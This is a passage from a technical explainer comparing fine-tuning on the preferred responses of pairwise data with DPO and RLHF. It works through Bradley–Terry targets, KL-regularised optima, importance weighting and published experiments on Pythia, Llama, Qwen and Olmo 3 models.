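The rejected responses contain much of the information that saturation hides. When both responses come from one sampler, dividing a response's share of the winners by its share of the losers gives w/(1 − w). The logarithm of this ratio is −0.47 for A, 0.51 for B and 1.48 for C, so the steps from A to B and from B to C are almost equal, as they are for the true reward. If a developer shuffled the rejected responses among the records for the same prompt, a Bradley–Terry fit would return exactly this log ratio, by Pukdee and colleagues' result for independent draws. With the original pairs, the fit recovers r itself.

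### The judge's implicit distribution

Some developers may want the model to match the judge's implicit preference distribution p*, in which each response's probability is proportional to its strength s(y). The target for pairs equals p* only if μ(y)w(y) is proportional to s(y).

With pairs, the target differs from p* even if the sampler is uniform and so favours no response. If the sampler in the example produced A, B and C equally often, the target would be 0.189, 0.333 and 0.478, whereas p* is 0.077, 0.231 and 0.692. This gap shrinks as the number of candidates per set grows. With very many candidates, the target is proportional to μ(y)s(y), so it equals p* exactly when the sampler is uniform.

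Pairs can also match p* exactly if the responses are drawn from a suitable non-uniform sampler. In the example, this sampler would produce A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.28 and 0.54. But a developer would need to know the strengths to construct it, and would then not need the comparisons. Repeating the procedure doesn't help either. If a model has already reached p*, another round of pairs moves it away, to probabilities of 0.025, 0.160 and 0.815 for A, B and C.

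No language model samples uniformly, and a uniform sample of all possible text would be almost entirely gibberish. A reward model avoids the problem because it can recover p* from any distribution of pairs that covers every possible pair. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that a separate reward model is not even necessary. If the language model's own log-probability serves as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss for a record is

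−log σ(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)),

and the best possible model is p* itself. This is DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference, and it requires the rejected response.

A different way of arranging the comparisons would also work. Dumoulin and colleagues cite psychology experiments by Sanborn and Griffiths and by Peterson and others, in which people choose between a current option and a new proposal, and the chosen option becomes the current one. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw from a distribution by taking many small random steps. If the proposals come from μ and the judge follows Bradley–Terry, direct calculation shows that the current response is, in the long run, distributed in proportion to μ(y)s(y). To see why, compare how often A replaces B with how often B replaces A. Both frequencies are proportional to

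μ(A) s(A) μ(B) s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)),

so the shares stay constant.

If proposals are uniform, the chain's long-run distribution is p*. If they come from the example's sampler, it is 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, which is the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1. A long chain of pairwise choices can therefore reach a distribution that choices between fresh pairs would not, but the comparisons must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result.

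### Whether a limited shift is an advantage

The small shift can also be a safeguard, because judges make mistakes and strong optimisation can amplify them. If a reward model overrates a rare, bad response by 2, the error multiplies that response's weight in the KL-regularised optimum by 7.4 at β = 1 and by about 500 million at β = 0.1. Training on the winners of pairs can at most double the response's share in one round, however large the error.

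Experiments by Wang and colleagues support saturating the reward. When a response's win probability against the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw Bradley–Terry reward with β = 1 increases the ratio of its probability after training to its probability under the original model about tenfold. Their transformed reward, the logarithm of the win probability, increases that ratio by a factor of only 1.01. They argue that a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses, so a tenfold change would mostly amplify noise.

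They tested both rewards on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a range of penalties and separate models as evaluators. The transformed reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the raw rewards led to worse results once the model had moved far from its starting point, which suggests it was exploiting errors in the reward model.

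Gui and colleagues defend implicit limits for another reason. KL divergence is hard to estimate for long text, and an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. Even an accurate estimate may not capture the changes that people notice. In their experiments, response lengths varied greatly in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect. Best-of-n sampling and training on the winners of pairs both limit the shift without estimating the divergence.

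These are good arguments for a limit, but they do not justify the particular one this method imposes. The size of that limit depends on the data, not on how far the developer trusts the judge. Random label errors shrink the shift, as a cautious developer would want, but consistent errors do not. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question are correct and half are flattering but wrong. If annotators prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, its share rises from 50% to 70%. If they prefer the flattering answer 90% of the time, its share rises by the same amount.

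A developer with an excellent judge has the opposite problem, because one round of pairs cannot make full use of its judgements. Changing β in reinforcement learning or DPO requires another training run but no new labels. Getting a larger shift by training on the winners of pairs requires stricter filtering, bigger candidate sets or more rounds. Wang and colleagues use a reward that saturates, but the developer can control its strength and where it begins to level off by choosing β and the reference response. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the model's own responses. Training on the winners of pairs in effect uses a random response from the sampler as the reference, so the reward begins to level off much earlier.

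### Win rate as the standard

When the five goals disagree, Zhang and Ranganath favour win rate. Their proof that no other evaluation is consistent with the preference data depends on two requirements. The first, preference-consistency, requires that for a single prompt, response and opposing response, the score be an increasing function h of the probability that the judge prefers the response. The second, prevalence-consistency, requires that if a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score be the same weighted average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

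Together, these requirements leave little freedom. Any discrete distribution is a mixture of single responses. The first requirement fixes the score of each single case, and the second forces the evaluation to average these scores. The result is

the average of h(P(y ≻ y')) over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses.

The proof is sound, but its second requirement rules out any credit for variety. Suppose a user asks for a story idea and two ideas are equally good. A model that always gives the first, one that always gives the second and one that alternates between them must all receive the same score. The KL penalty is not a win rate either, and Zhang and Ranganath treat it as protection against overfitting to estimated preferences. A developer who wants to match p* or the conditioned sampler wants a particular distribution rather than the highest average score. Choosing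 that goal means rejecting the second requirement, but it is not a mistake.

The argument also leaves h and the opponent for the developer to choose, which matters when the judge does not follow Bradley–Terry.

A further assumption is that the preference probability measures what the developer cares about, which may be false when users differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y'))), where b measures how sharply choices respond to utility. Suppose that b = 5 and that 10% of users get a utility of 1 from the first response and 0 from the second, while the other 90% get 0 from the first and 0.05 from the second. Direct calculation shows that the second response wins 50.7% of comparisons, although its average utility is only 0.045, compared with 0.1 for the first.

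A better method cannot always repair this. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides only one comparison, every method has some population for which the best possible average utility is at least

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

times what the method achieves. At b = 5, this factor is 2.5. The choice of opponent still matters. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted competitor can beat more than half the time, has a worst case that matches this bound. Reinforcement learning from a single fitted reward and DPO can do far worse when a KL limit applies, with a loss that can grow exponentially in b.

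Win rate is therefore a sensible default for a developer who has only comparisons and no other goal, but it does not replace deciding what the model is for.

### Conditions for each goal

The conditions below apply to one round of training on all the winners, with both responses in each pair drawn independently from μ.

| Goal | The target meets it exactly if | Ideal shares of A, B and C in the example |
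|---|---|---|
| Sampler conditioned on winning | μ is the sampler that the developer has in mind | 0.462, 0.375, 0.163 |
| Highest expected reward | all of the sampler's responses already have the highest reward | 0, 0, 1 |
| Highest win rate against a fixed opponent | all of the sampler's responses have the same win probability against that opponent, and no other response has a higher one | 0, 0, 1 |
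| KL-regularised reward, with μ as reference | log w(y) = r(y)/β + constant | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 at β = 1; 0.423, 0.366, 0.211 at β = 2 |
| Judge's implicit distribution p* | μ(y)w(y) is proportional to s(y); a uniform sampler achieves this only in the limit of many candidates, unless all strengths are equal | 0.077, 0.231, 0.692 |

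## Checking what a finite training run reaches

Training would reach the target distribution with unlimited capacity and data. A real run starts from a particular model, usually uses one chosen response per prompt, and stops after a limited number of steps. The theory predicts the direction of the first step exactly. After that, the outcome depends on how the developer weights the records and how often the run repeats them.

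### The first step

Suppose that the model π starts as an exact copy of the sampler μ, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses is

Σ chosen(y) ∇ log π(y) = 2 Σ μ(y) w(y) ∇ log π(y).

The model's win rate against the sampler is Σ π(y) w(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the gradient of the win rate is

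Σ π(y) w(y) ∇ log π(y).

This is the policy gradient that reinforcement learning would follow with w as the reward. At the start, π equals μ, so the likelihood gradient is exactly twice the policy gradient, and the factor of 2 affects only the step size. The result holds for any network and any judge, with or without the Bradley–Terry model.

The two gradients differ once training changes the model's probabilities. The likelihood gradient keeps the weights μ(y)w(y) because the data stay the same, while the policy gradient uses the model's current probabilities. The table shows both gradients for the three-response example, using a model with one adjustable score per response.

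| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gradient at the sampler | −0.1380 | 0.0750 | 0.0630 |
| Win-rate gradient at the sampler | −0.0690 | 0.0375 | 0.0315 |
| Likelihood gradient at the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-rate gradient at the target | −0.0740 | 0.0300 | 0.0440 |

At the target, likelihood training stops, although the win-rate gradient now favours C more strongly than it did at the start.

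*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two gradients side by side: supervised fine-tuning averages over the recorded data, and reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses. *GFT* (2026) uses importance sampling to rewrite the first as an average of the second kind. For the winners of pairs, this gives

Σ π(y) [chosen(y)/π(y)] ∇ log π(y),

so likelihood training acts like reinforcement learning with the reward chosen(y)/π(y). This reward is 2w(y) at the start. It shrinks for any response that the model learns to produce more often, and at the target it equals 1 for every response, which leaves nothing to improve.

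The fixed weights also make the method stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that without negative examples, the objective is bounded above, so training cannot diverge by increasing it without limit.

### A lower bound on the win rate

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same relationship as a bound. It rests on the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which is an equality only at u = 1. Set u = π(y)/μ(y), multiply both sides by μ(y)R(y) for a reward R that is never negative, and sum over responses:

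Σ π(y) R(y) ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) log π(y) + constant.

The left side is the model's expected reward. If R is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the right side is the average log-likelihood of the responses that passed, up to a constant and a positive factor. Training on selected data therefore maximises a lower bound on the model's pass rate. Qin and Springenberg note that this connection is old in reinforcement learning but consider it underexplored for large models.

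For the winners of pairs, the natural choice is R = w. Its average over the sampler is one half, so the bound becomes

win rate against μ ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ chosen(y) log[π(y)/μ(y)].

The sum is how much training has lowered the loss on chosen responses. If training started from the sampler and has lowered the model's true loss by 0.02 nats per response, the model wins at least 51% of comparisons with the sampler.

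| Model | A | B | C | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Target | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.636 | 0.447 |
| C 99% of the time | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.812 | −1.19 |

Near the sampler, the gap between the win rate and the bound grows with the square of u − 1, so the two have the same value and slope at the sampler. This is the first-gradient result in another form. Further from the sampler, the bound becomes useless. It falls below one half for a model that wins 64% of comparisons, and below zero for one that wins 81%.

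Qin and Springenberg illustrate the shortfall with a choice between two levers. The left one pays out half the time and the right one always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, and the developer keeps only the pulls that paid out. The right lever then makes up two thirds of the data, so a model that imitates the data earns 5/6 per pull on average, although it could earn 1 by always pulling the right lever.

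### Weighting the records by importance

Their remedy is to replace μ in the inequality with a distribution q of the developer's choice. Setting u = π(y)/q(y) leads to the loss

−[q(y)/μ(y)] log π(y)

for each selected record. The bound tightens as q approaches the current model. If q equals the current model and the optimiser treats the weight as a constant, the average gradient on the winners of pairs is 2 Σ π(y) w(y) ∇ log π(y). That is twice the policy gradient throughout training, and the three-response model would end up always answering C. In the lever example, the weighted loss recovers the policy that always pulls the right lever.

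Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. The information comes from μ, because dividing by μ(y) removes the advantage of responses that the sampler produces often. So the method needs the sampler's probability for every response.

The weights also must not grow too large. A response's weight is the product of one factor per token, so if each of 500 tokens is just 2% more likely under q than under μ, the weight is about 20,000. Qin and Springenberg use a delayed copy of the model as q and clip or smooth the weights, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound.

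Qin and Springenberg tested the loss by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces. The trained model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1% compared with 60.6%, and on MATH500 the two were nearly equal. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, is a difference of three problems out of 30. The traces came from another developer's model, whose probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model in place of μ. The experiment therefore supports the weighting as a practical technique more than it tests the bound.

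Their simulated robot tasks match the theory more closely, because they estimated the reference policy from all the data before filtering. They selected the top 10% of recorded attempts and sampled the better ones more often. On varied data, adding importance weights to this quality sampling raised the score on a walking task from 66.2 to 75.8, but it raised the scores on two other tasks by less than two points. On data from expert policies, the weights made little difference.

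### Weights without the sampler

*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each record by the model's own probability of the response, π(y), rather than using the sampler's probabilities. This factor is again treated as a constant. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that it cancels an implicit reward in ordinary fine-tuning. Viewed as a policy gradient, ordinary fine-tuning gives the recorded response a reward of 1/π(y), which is very large when the model gives that response a low probability.

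They prove that DFT gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model assigns unequal probabilities to the recorded responses. The reward in this proof is 1 for reproducing the recorded response and 0 for anything else. That may suit a mathematics problem with one worked solution, but it is a poor fit for preference data. On the winners of pairs, the average DFT gradient is the gradient of

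Σ chosen(y) π(y),

the probability that the model's response matches a randomly drawn winner. The best way to match is always to give the most common winner. In the example that is A, which wins only 38.5% of its comparisons. By direct calculation, even the first step from the sampler makes A more likely and B and C less likely. Multiplying by π(y) is safe here only if the developer also divides by μ(y).

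Zhu, Su and colleagues find a different problem in DFT. The model concentrates on records to which it already assigns high probability, which increases their weights further, and it drifts away from the base model π_base. Their anchored version adds a penalty of 0.05 times the KL divergence KL(π_base ‖ π). The gradient of this penalty is zero at the base model, so the penalty would not change the first step in the example, but it limits later drift.

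The table gives average accuracy in their tests. They trained LLaMA-2-7B for three epochs (passes over the data) for the medical questions, and Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch for mathematics.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 records | Medical, 100,000 records | Maths, 10,000 records | Maths, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
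| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The anchored version did best in all four columns, though DFT was slightly ahead with 30,000 mathematics records. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not produce similar gains, so the penalty seems to help mainly in combination with the weights. These datasets contain solutions and exam answers, so they do not show how either method would behave on mediocre responses that were preferred to other mediocre ones.

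### Limiting the size of each step

Another approach leaves the records' weights almost unchanged and limits how far the model moves. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows the clipping rule of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The method divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under a recent copy. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε (ε = 0.28 in the main experiments), the token contributes no gradient until the copy is updated, which happens every few steps.

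Just after an update to the copy, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore mostly slows the model's progress towards the data instead of changing its direction. When the researchers never updated the copy, the model learned little. It scored 13.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 11.3 before training and 22.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on long solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average mathematics score from 38.0 to 48.0, and the proximal version raised it to 47.0. The two methods differed more on other tasks, such as IFEval, which tests instruction following. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 73.9 to 54.4, while the proximal version lowered it only to 73.0.

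In a smaller experiment, Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by win rate, the proximal model reached 11.4% and the ordinary one 17.9%. Training the proximal model for twice as many steps raised its score to 17.4%. After DPO, however, the proximal model trained for the original number of steps reached 36.4% and the ordinary one 26.5%. On this evidence, smaller steps may leave a better starting point for further training, but they do not make fine-tuning on chosen responses a better final method.

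### One chosen response per prompt

The derivation of the target assumed unlimited records for each prompt, but many datasets have only one. The loss for such a prompt is −log π(y_w), which is lowest when the model gives y_w probability 1. A network large enough to fit the training set perfectly would always give the one recorded winner for each prompt instead of matching the distribution of winners. Given 1,000 different training prompts that all resemble the example, it would always answer A on about 462 of them, B on about 375 and C on about 163.

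Memorisation would not show up in the average win rate on the training prompts, which would still be 0.545 because each memorised response is a random draw from the target. But the model would have lost its variety, and what it memorised may not help on new prompts.

A model learns about frequencies across prompts. If it is trained on many similar questions with different winners and cannot yet tell the questions apart, it minimises its loss by matching the proportions of the winners. During the first epoch every record is new, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient with unlimited data. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower its training loss by memorising which winner belongs to which prompt.

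Zhu, Xie and colleagues observed signs of this. They trained on the mathematics data for about ten epochs and tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. With ordinary fine-tuning, entropy dropped sharply after each epoch, and the same sawtooth pattern appeared with the UltraFeedback winners. They interpret it as possible overfitting. A model can become more certain without memorising anything, but steady progress towards the target would not explain drops that coincide with the start of a new epoch. In the three-response example, reaching the target would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.02 nats.

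A more direct test is to compare the loss on training records with the loss on held-out chosen responses. If the first keeps falling while the second rises, the model is moving away from the target. However, moving from the sampler to the target lowers the loss by at most 0.69 nats per response. If the starting model differs from the sampler by just 0.01 nats per token, the difference over a 500-token response is 5 nats, so most of the fall in the loss would come from learning to write like the sampler, not from learning the judge's preferences.

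### Why rejected responses can become more likely

The loss on chosen responses has no term for rejected ones, but it still affects their likelihood. If a model starts at the sampler and reaches the target, the average log-likelihood of the rejected responses changes by

Σ rejected(y) log[chosen(y)/μ(y)] = 2 E[log 2w(y)] − KL(chosen ‖ μ),

where E averages over the sampler. The average of 2w(y) is 1, so the average of its logarithm is at most zero, and the KL divergence is never negative. The change can therefore never be positive. In the example it is −0.12 nats. If the rejected responses become more likely on average, either the model did not start at the sampler or it has not reached the target.

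Developers often train a model on responses that other models wrote, so the starting model often differs from the sampler. If it differs by 5 nats per response, learning the sampler's style raises the log-likelihood of a typical sampled response by 5 nats, whether the judge chose or rejected it. Learning the preferences lowers the log-likelihood of rejected responses by only 0.8 nats on average, even if the judge never errs and the sampler never repeats a response. If style is unrelated to quality, the log-likelihood of rejected responses therefore still rises by about 4 nats.

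The second cause is that the two responses in a pair often share text. Suppose both begin with the same sentence, which the model gives a probability of 0.2, and each ending then has a probability of 0.5. Each response has a probability of 0.10. Training on the chosen response might raise the opening to 0.6 and the chosen ending to 0.7. The chosen response then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the rejected one has also risen, to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Similar wording can have the same effect without an identical opening, because the same parameters produce both responses. To a first approximation, a training step on y_w changes log π(y_l) in proportion to the inner product of ∇ log π(y_w) and ∇ log π(y_l), which is positive when similar parameter changes make both responses more likely.

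A rise in the likelihood of the rejected response therefore doesn't prove that training failed. In the example with the shared opening, the model was equally likely to produce either response before training, and afterwards it produced the chosen one more than twice as often as the rejected one.

### The Pythia experiment

Zhang and Ranganath tested whether real runs reach the win rate of 0.5 + 2 Var[w] that their theorem predicts for the target. For each dataset (OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data), they first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b on all the responses, both preferred and dispreferred. This made the starting model an approximation of the sampler, as the theorem requires.

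They trained another copy of Pythia-2.8b as the judge, and it predicted the preferred response in a pair with 68.8% accuracy. Because this judge supplied both the training labels and the win rates, its preferences were correct by definition within the experiment. They also multiplied its log-odds by five to simulate stronger preferences, which raises a preference probability of 0.60 to 0.88.

On OpenAssistant, supervised fine-tuning performed as predicted, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fell well short of its prediction. DPO matched its prediction with a strong penalty but not with a weak one. In theory, lowering β should bring RLHF's target ever closer to the best possible win rate, but its actual win rate on OpenAssistant was 58% at β = 1, peaked at 67% at β = 0.1 and then fell to between 62% and 64% at the two smaller values.

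When Zhang and Ranganath gave the algorithm the judge's own preferences, the results got worse, with win rates between 44% and 54%, so an imperfect reward model was not the main problem. Across all their variants, the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of objective or β did. They conclude that the difficulty lies in optimisation, and that supervised fine-tuning has the least ambitious target of the three methods but is the easiest to optimise.

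RLHF fell short of its own prediction, but that does not make it the weaker method. On the Anthropic data it reached 70%, above the ceiling of 2/3 for the winners of pairs. Supervised fine-tuning matched its prediction only approximately. Each win rate comes from 100 test prompts, and with one yes-or-no judgement per prompt the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. A less decisive judge would have made the predicted gain smaller and harder to detect.

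### Predicting the win rate of a new run

To make the same comparison for another dataset, a developer needs fresh responses from the sampler and the same judge for the labels, the prediction and the final evaluation.

The variance of the observed win shares overestimates the variance of w. If each response faces n random opponents, chance adds E[w(1 − w)]/n to the variance of the observed shares. In the example with n = 4, this would raise the predicted win rate from 0.545 to 0.659. With n = 1, the predicted win rate would be 1 for any judge, even one who decides by coin toss.

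Counting cycles among triples of responses, the method described earlier, avoids this bias. With one triple for each of 1,000 prompts like the example, or 3,000 comparisons in total, the prediction has a standard error of about 0.008. Another unbiased method is to compare each response with two independent opponents and double the share that beat both. But with the same number of comparisons, its standard error is about 0.023, half the size of the effect the developer hopes to detect.

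After training, the developer measures the model's win rate against the sampler on new prompts. About 500 comparisons are just enough to distinguish a win rate of 0.545 from 0.5, and 2,500 reduce the standard error to 0.01. The model has to sample responses at its normal probabilities, because a model that has reached the target in the example would win only 38.5% of comparisons if it always gave its most likely response, A.

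If the observed win rate is too low, the loss on unseen chosen responses helps explain why. A loss that is still falling suggests that the run stopped too early, while one that has started to rise suggests that the model has begun memorising its training data.

A high win rate against the original model can also mislead, because if that model was worse than the sampler, imitating any of the sampler's responses would have helped. To separate this effect from the effect of choosing preferred responses, the developer can train a second copy of the original model for the same number of steps on a randomly picked response from each pair. This copy's target is the sampler itself, so if both trained models have reached their targets, the model trained on preferred responses should have a win rate of about 0.5 + 2 Var[w] against the copy.

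## Deciding whether to train on the rejected responses as well

A developer who uses a public preference dataset often trains a newer and better model than the ones that wrote the responses. The chosen responses, which fine-tuning trains the model to imitate, may then be worse than what the model wrote before training, especially if poor responses were chosen because the rejected ones were even worse.

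The three-response example included such a model, with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses would lower its win rate against the sampler from 67.2% to 54.5%. If the judge follows Bradley–Terry, the KL-regularised optimum is the target of DPO on the same pairs with the model as its own reference. At β = 1, that optimum has shares of 0.036, 0.161 and 0.804, and a win rate of 76.9%.

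### What each loss learns from a pair

The two methods already differ at the first training step. When DPO starts, the model equals its reference and every record has the same weight, so the average update follows

(β/2) Σ [chosen(y) − rejected(y)] ∇ log π(y).

Write m for the average of the chosen and rejected distributions, which is the distribution of all the responses in the dataset. Since chosen = m + ½(chosen − rejected), the first step of fine-tuning on chosen responses follows

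Σ m(y) ∇ log π(y) + ½ Σ [chosen(y) − rejected(y)] ∇ log π(y).

The first sum teaches the model to write like the whole dataset, losers included. The second teaches it what distinguishes winners from losers. DPO's first step contains only the second sum, scaled by β. For the better model in the example, with one adjustable score per response, direct calculation gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
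| Imitating the whole dataset | +0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| Learning the preference | −0.138 | +0.075 | +0.063 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses (sum of both) | +0.262 | +0.075 | −0.337 |

The judge's preferences favour C, but the sampler rarely produces it, and here the sampler's habits outweigh the preferences.

If the model itself wrote all the responses, the first sum is zero on average and both methods start in the same direction. They separate later, because fine-tuning stops at its target while DPO usually has a more distant optimum. If the dataset is much better than the model, the first sum is useful, and DPO omits it.

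### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested both methods on responses from weak models. They started from UltraFeedback and removed every response written by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either DPO on the pairs or fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks.

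| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO on the same prompts raised it by 0.6. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against imitating weak responses than for training on weak pairs with DPO.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the chosen responses itself and a 3B model from the same family supplied the rejected ones, with nobody judging the pairs. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, so the direction of the preference mattered. Fine-tuning the model on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7. Geng and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. Their decoding method may also have contributed, because they always took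 the most likely next token. Responses sampled at random from the model's output distribution would have had no average effect on the first training step.

They then applied the idea to the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Its developers had used large models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them, and the judging cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from a 3B model, labelled as better than responses from a 1.5B model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. They report that the chosen responses must not be much worse than the trained model's own. When this condition was met, the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

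### When the difference runs away

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how DPO can train a model to exceed the quality of its training data. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
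| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

DPO on weak pairs did very well on the chosen measure but failed by any other, because the model had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

Nothing stopped it because every label in this dataset favours more headings, and the loss, −log σ(z), keeps falling as z grows, so no finite gap between the two likelihoods minimises it. In Bradley–Terry terms, a preference that never varies implies an infinite difference in reward, which a penalty of any fixed size β is too weak to counter. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the model goes.

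In theory, a model trained by imitation stops adding headings once it uses as many as the data does. Fine-tuning on chosen responses is therefore less likely to produce too many headings than training on the rejected ones as well, but a real run can still overshoot. The run on nine-heading answers ended at 24.6 headings per answer, which the target distribution cannot explain.

### Olmo 3's comparison

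*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports a similar comparison for a model that reasons at length before answering. Its developers took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge. They then trained a 7B checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The averages below cover ten benchmarks, and the other columns show some of those benchmarks individually.

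| | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 70.3 | 76.1 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen | 64.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO | 72.9 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen responses) | 83.2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected ones) | 35.1 | 55.8 | 11.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |

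Fine-tuning lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered the scores on MMLU, IFEval and BigBench-Hard (a set of reasoning tasks). The table has no error bars, and *Olmo 3* warns that the scores in its next comparison come from one run. A one-point change on a single benchmark may therefore mean little, but a drop on all ten is hard to attribute to chance.

This result is harder to explain than the one with weak UltraFeedback pairs, because the model that wrote the chosen responses beat the checkpoint on every benchmark. The developers conjecture that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the checkpoint had already learned from. This is plausible because they tested many of the coding answers in the earlier fine-tuning data and verified that responses to precise instructions met the constraints. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other developers,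 but not for correctness. However, they did not test the conjecture, and a 7B model may instead have been unable to copy a 32B model's reasoning without losing some of its own.

The DPO model was still ahead after reinforcement learning. In the single-run comparison, it rose from 72.7 to 74.1, while the fine-tuned model rose from 70.1 to 71.9.

### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses dominates and the rejected ones matter little. Part of their argument is a formula for the DPO optimum:

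π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [chosen(y)/rejected(y)]^(1/β).

To derive it, suppose that the chosen and rejected responses in a record are independent. A record then has y chosen and y' rejected with probability chosen(y) rejected(y'), and the reverse with probability chosen(y') rejected(y). Write h(y) for β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. DPO predicts that y wins with probability σ(h(y) − h(y')), and it minimises its loss on the pair when this equals the share of such records in which y is chosen. The log-odds must therefore agree:

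h(y) − h(y') = log[chosen(y)/rejected(y)] − log[chosen(y')/rejected(y')].

Setting h(y) = log[chosen(y)/rejected(y)] plus a constant satisfies this for every pair at once. Solving for π(y) gives the formula, and the derivation does not require a Bradley–Terry judge.

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, the reference cancels and DPO's optimum is the distribution of chosen responses, which is also the target of fine-tuning on them. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, but they note that developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1, where the limit disappears. For example, if answers A, B and C make up 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the chosen responses and the reference is the example's sampler, the optimum gives C a probability of 0.5 at β = 1, 0.87 at β = 0.5 and almost 1 at β = 0.1.

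The independence assumption fails for pairs that a judge has labelled. In the example, the rejected response is A in 78% of the records where A is chosen, but in 66% of those where C is chosen. With the sampler as reference and β = 1, the formula gives shares of 0.285, 0.380 and 0.335, while the DPO optimum is 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The formula is exact for the shuffled records and the unjudged pairs discussed earlier, because the two responses are independent.

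The experiments don't depend on the formula. Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five responses of different quality, ranked by a reward model, and used DPO to train the same supervised checkpoint that Tülu 3 started from. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, which scores answers by their win rate against fixed reference answers and corrects for length. The checkpoint scored 12.7 before DPO.

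| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
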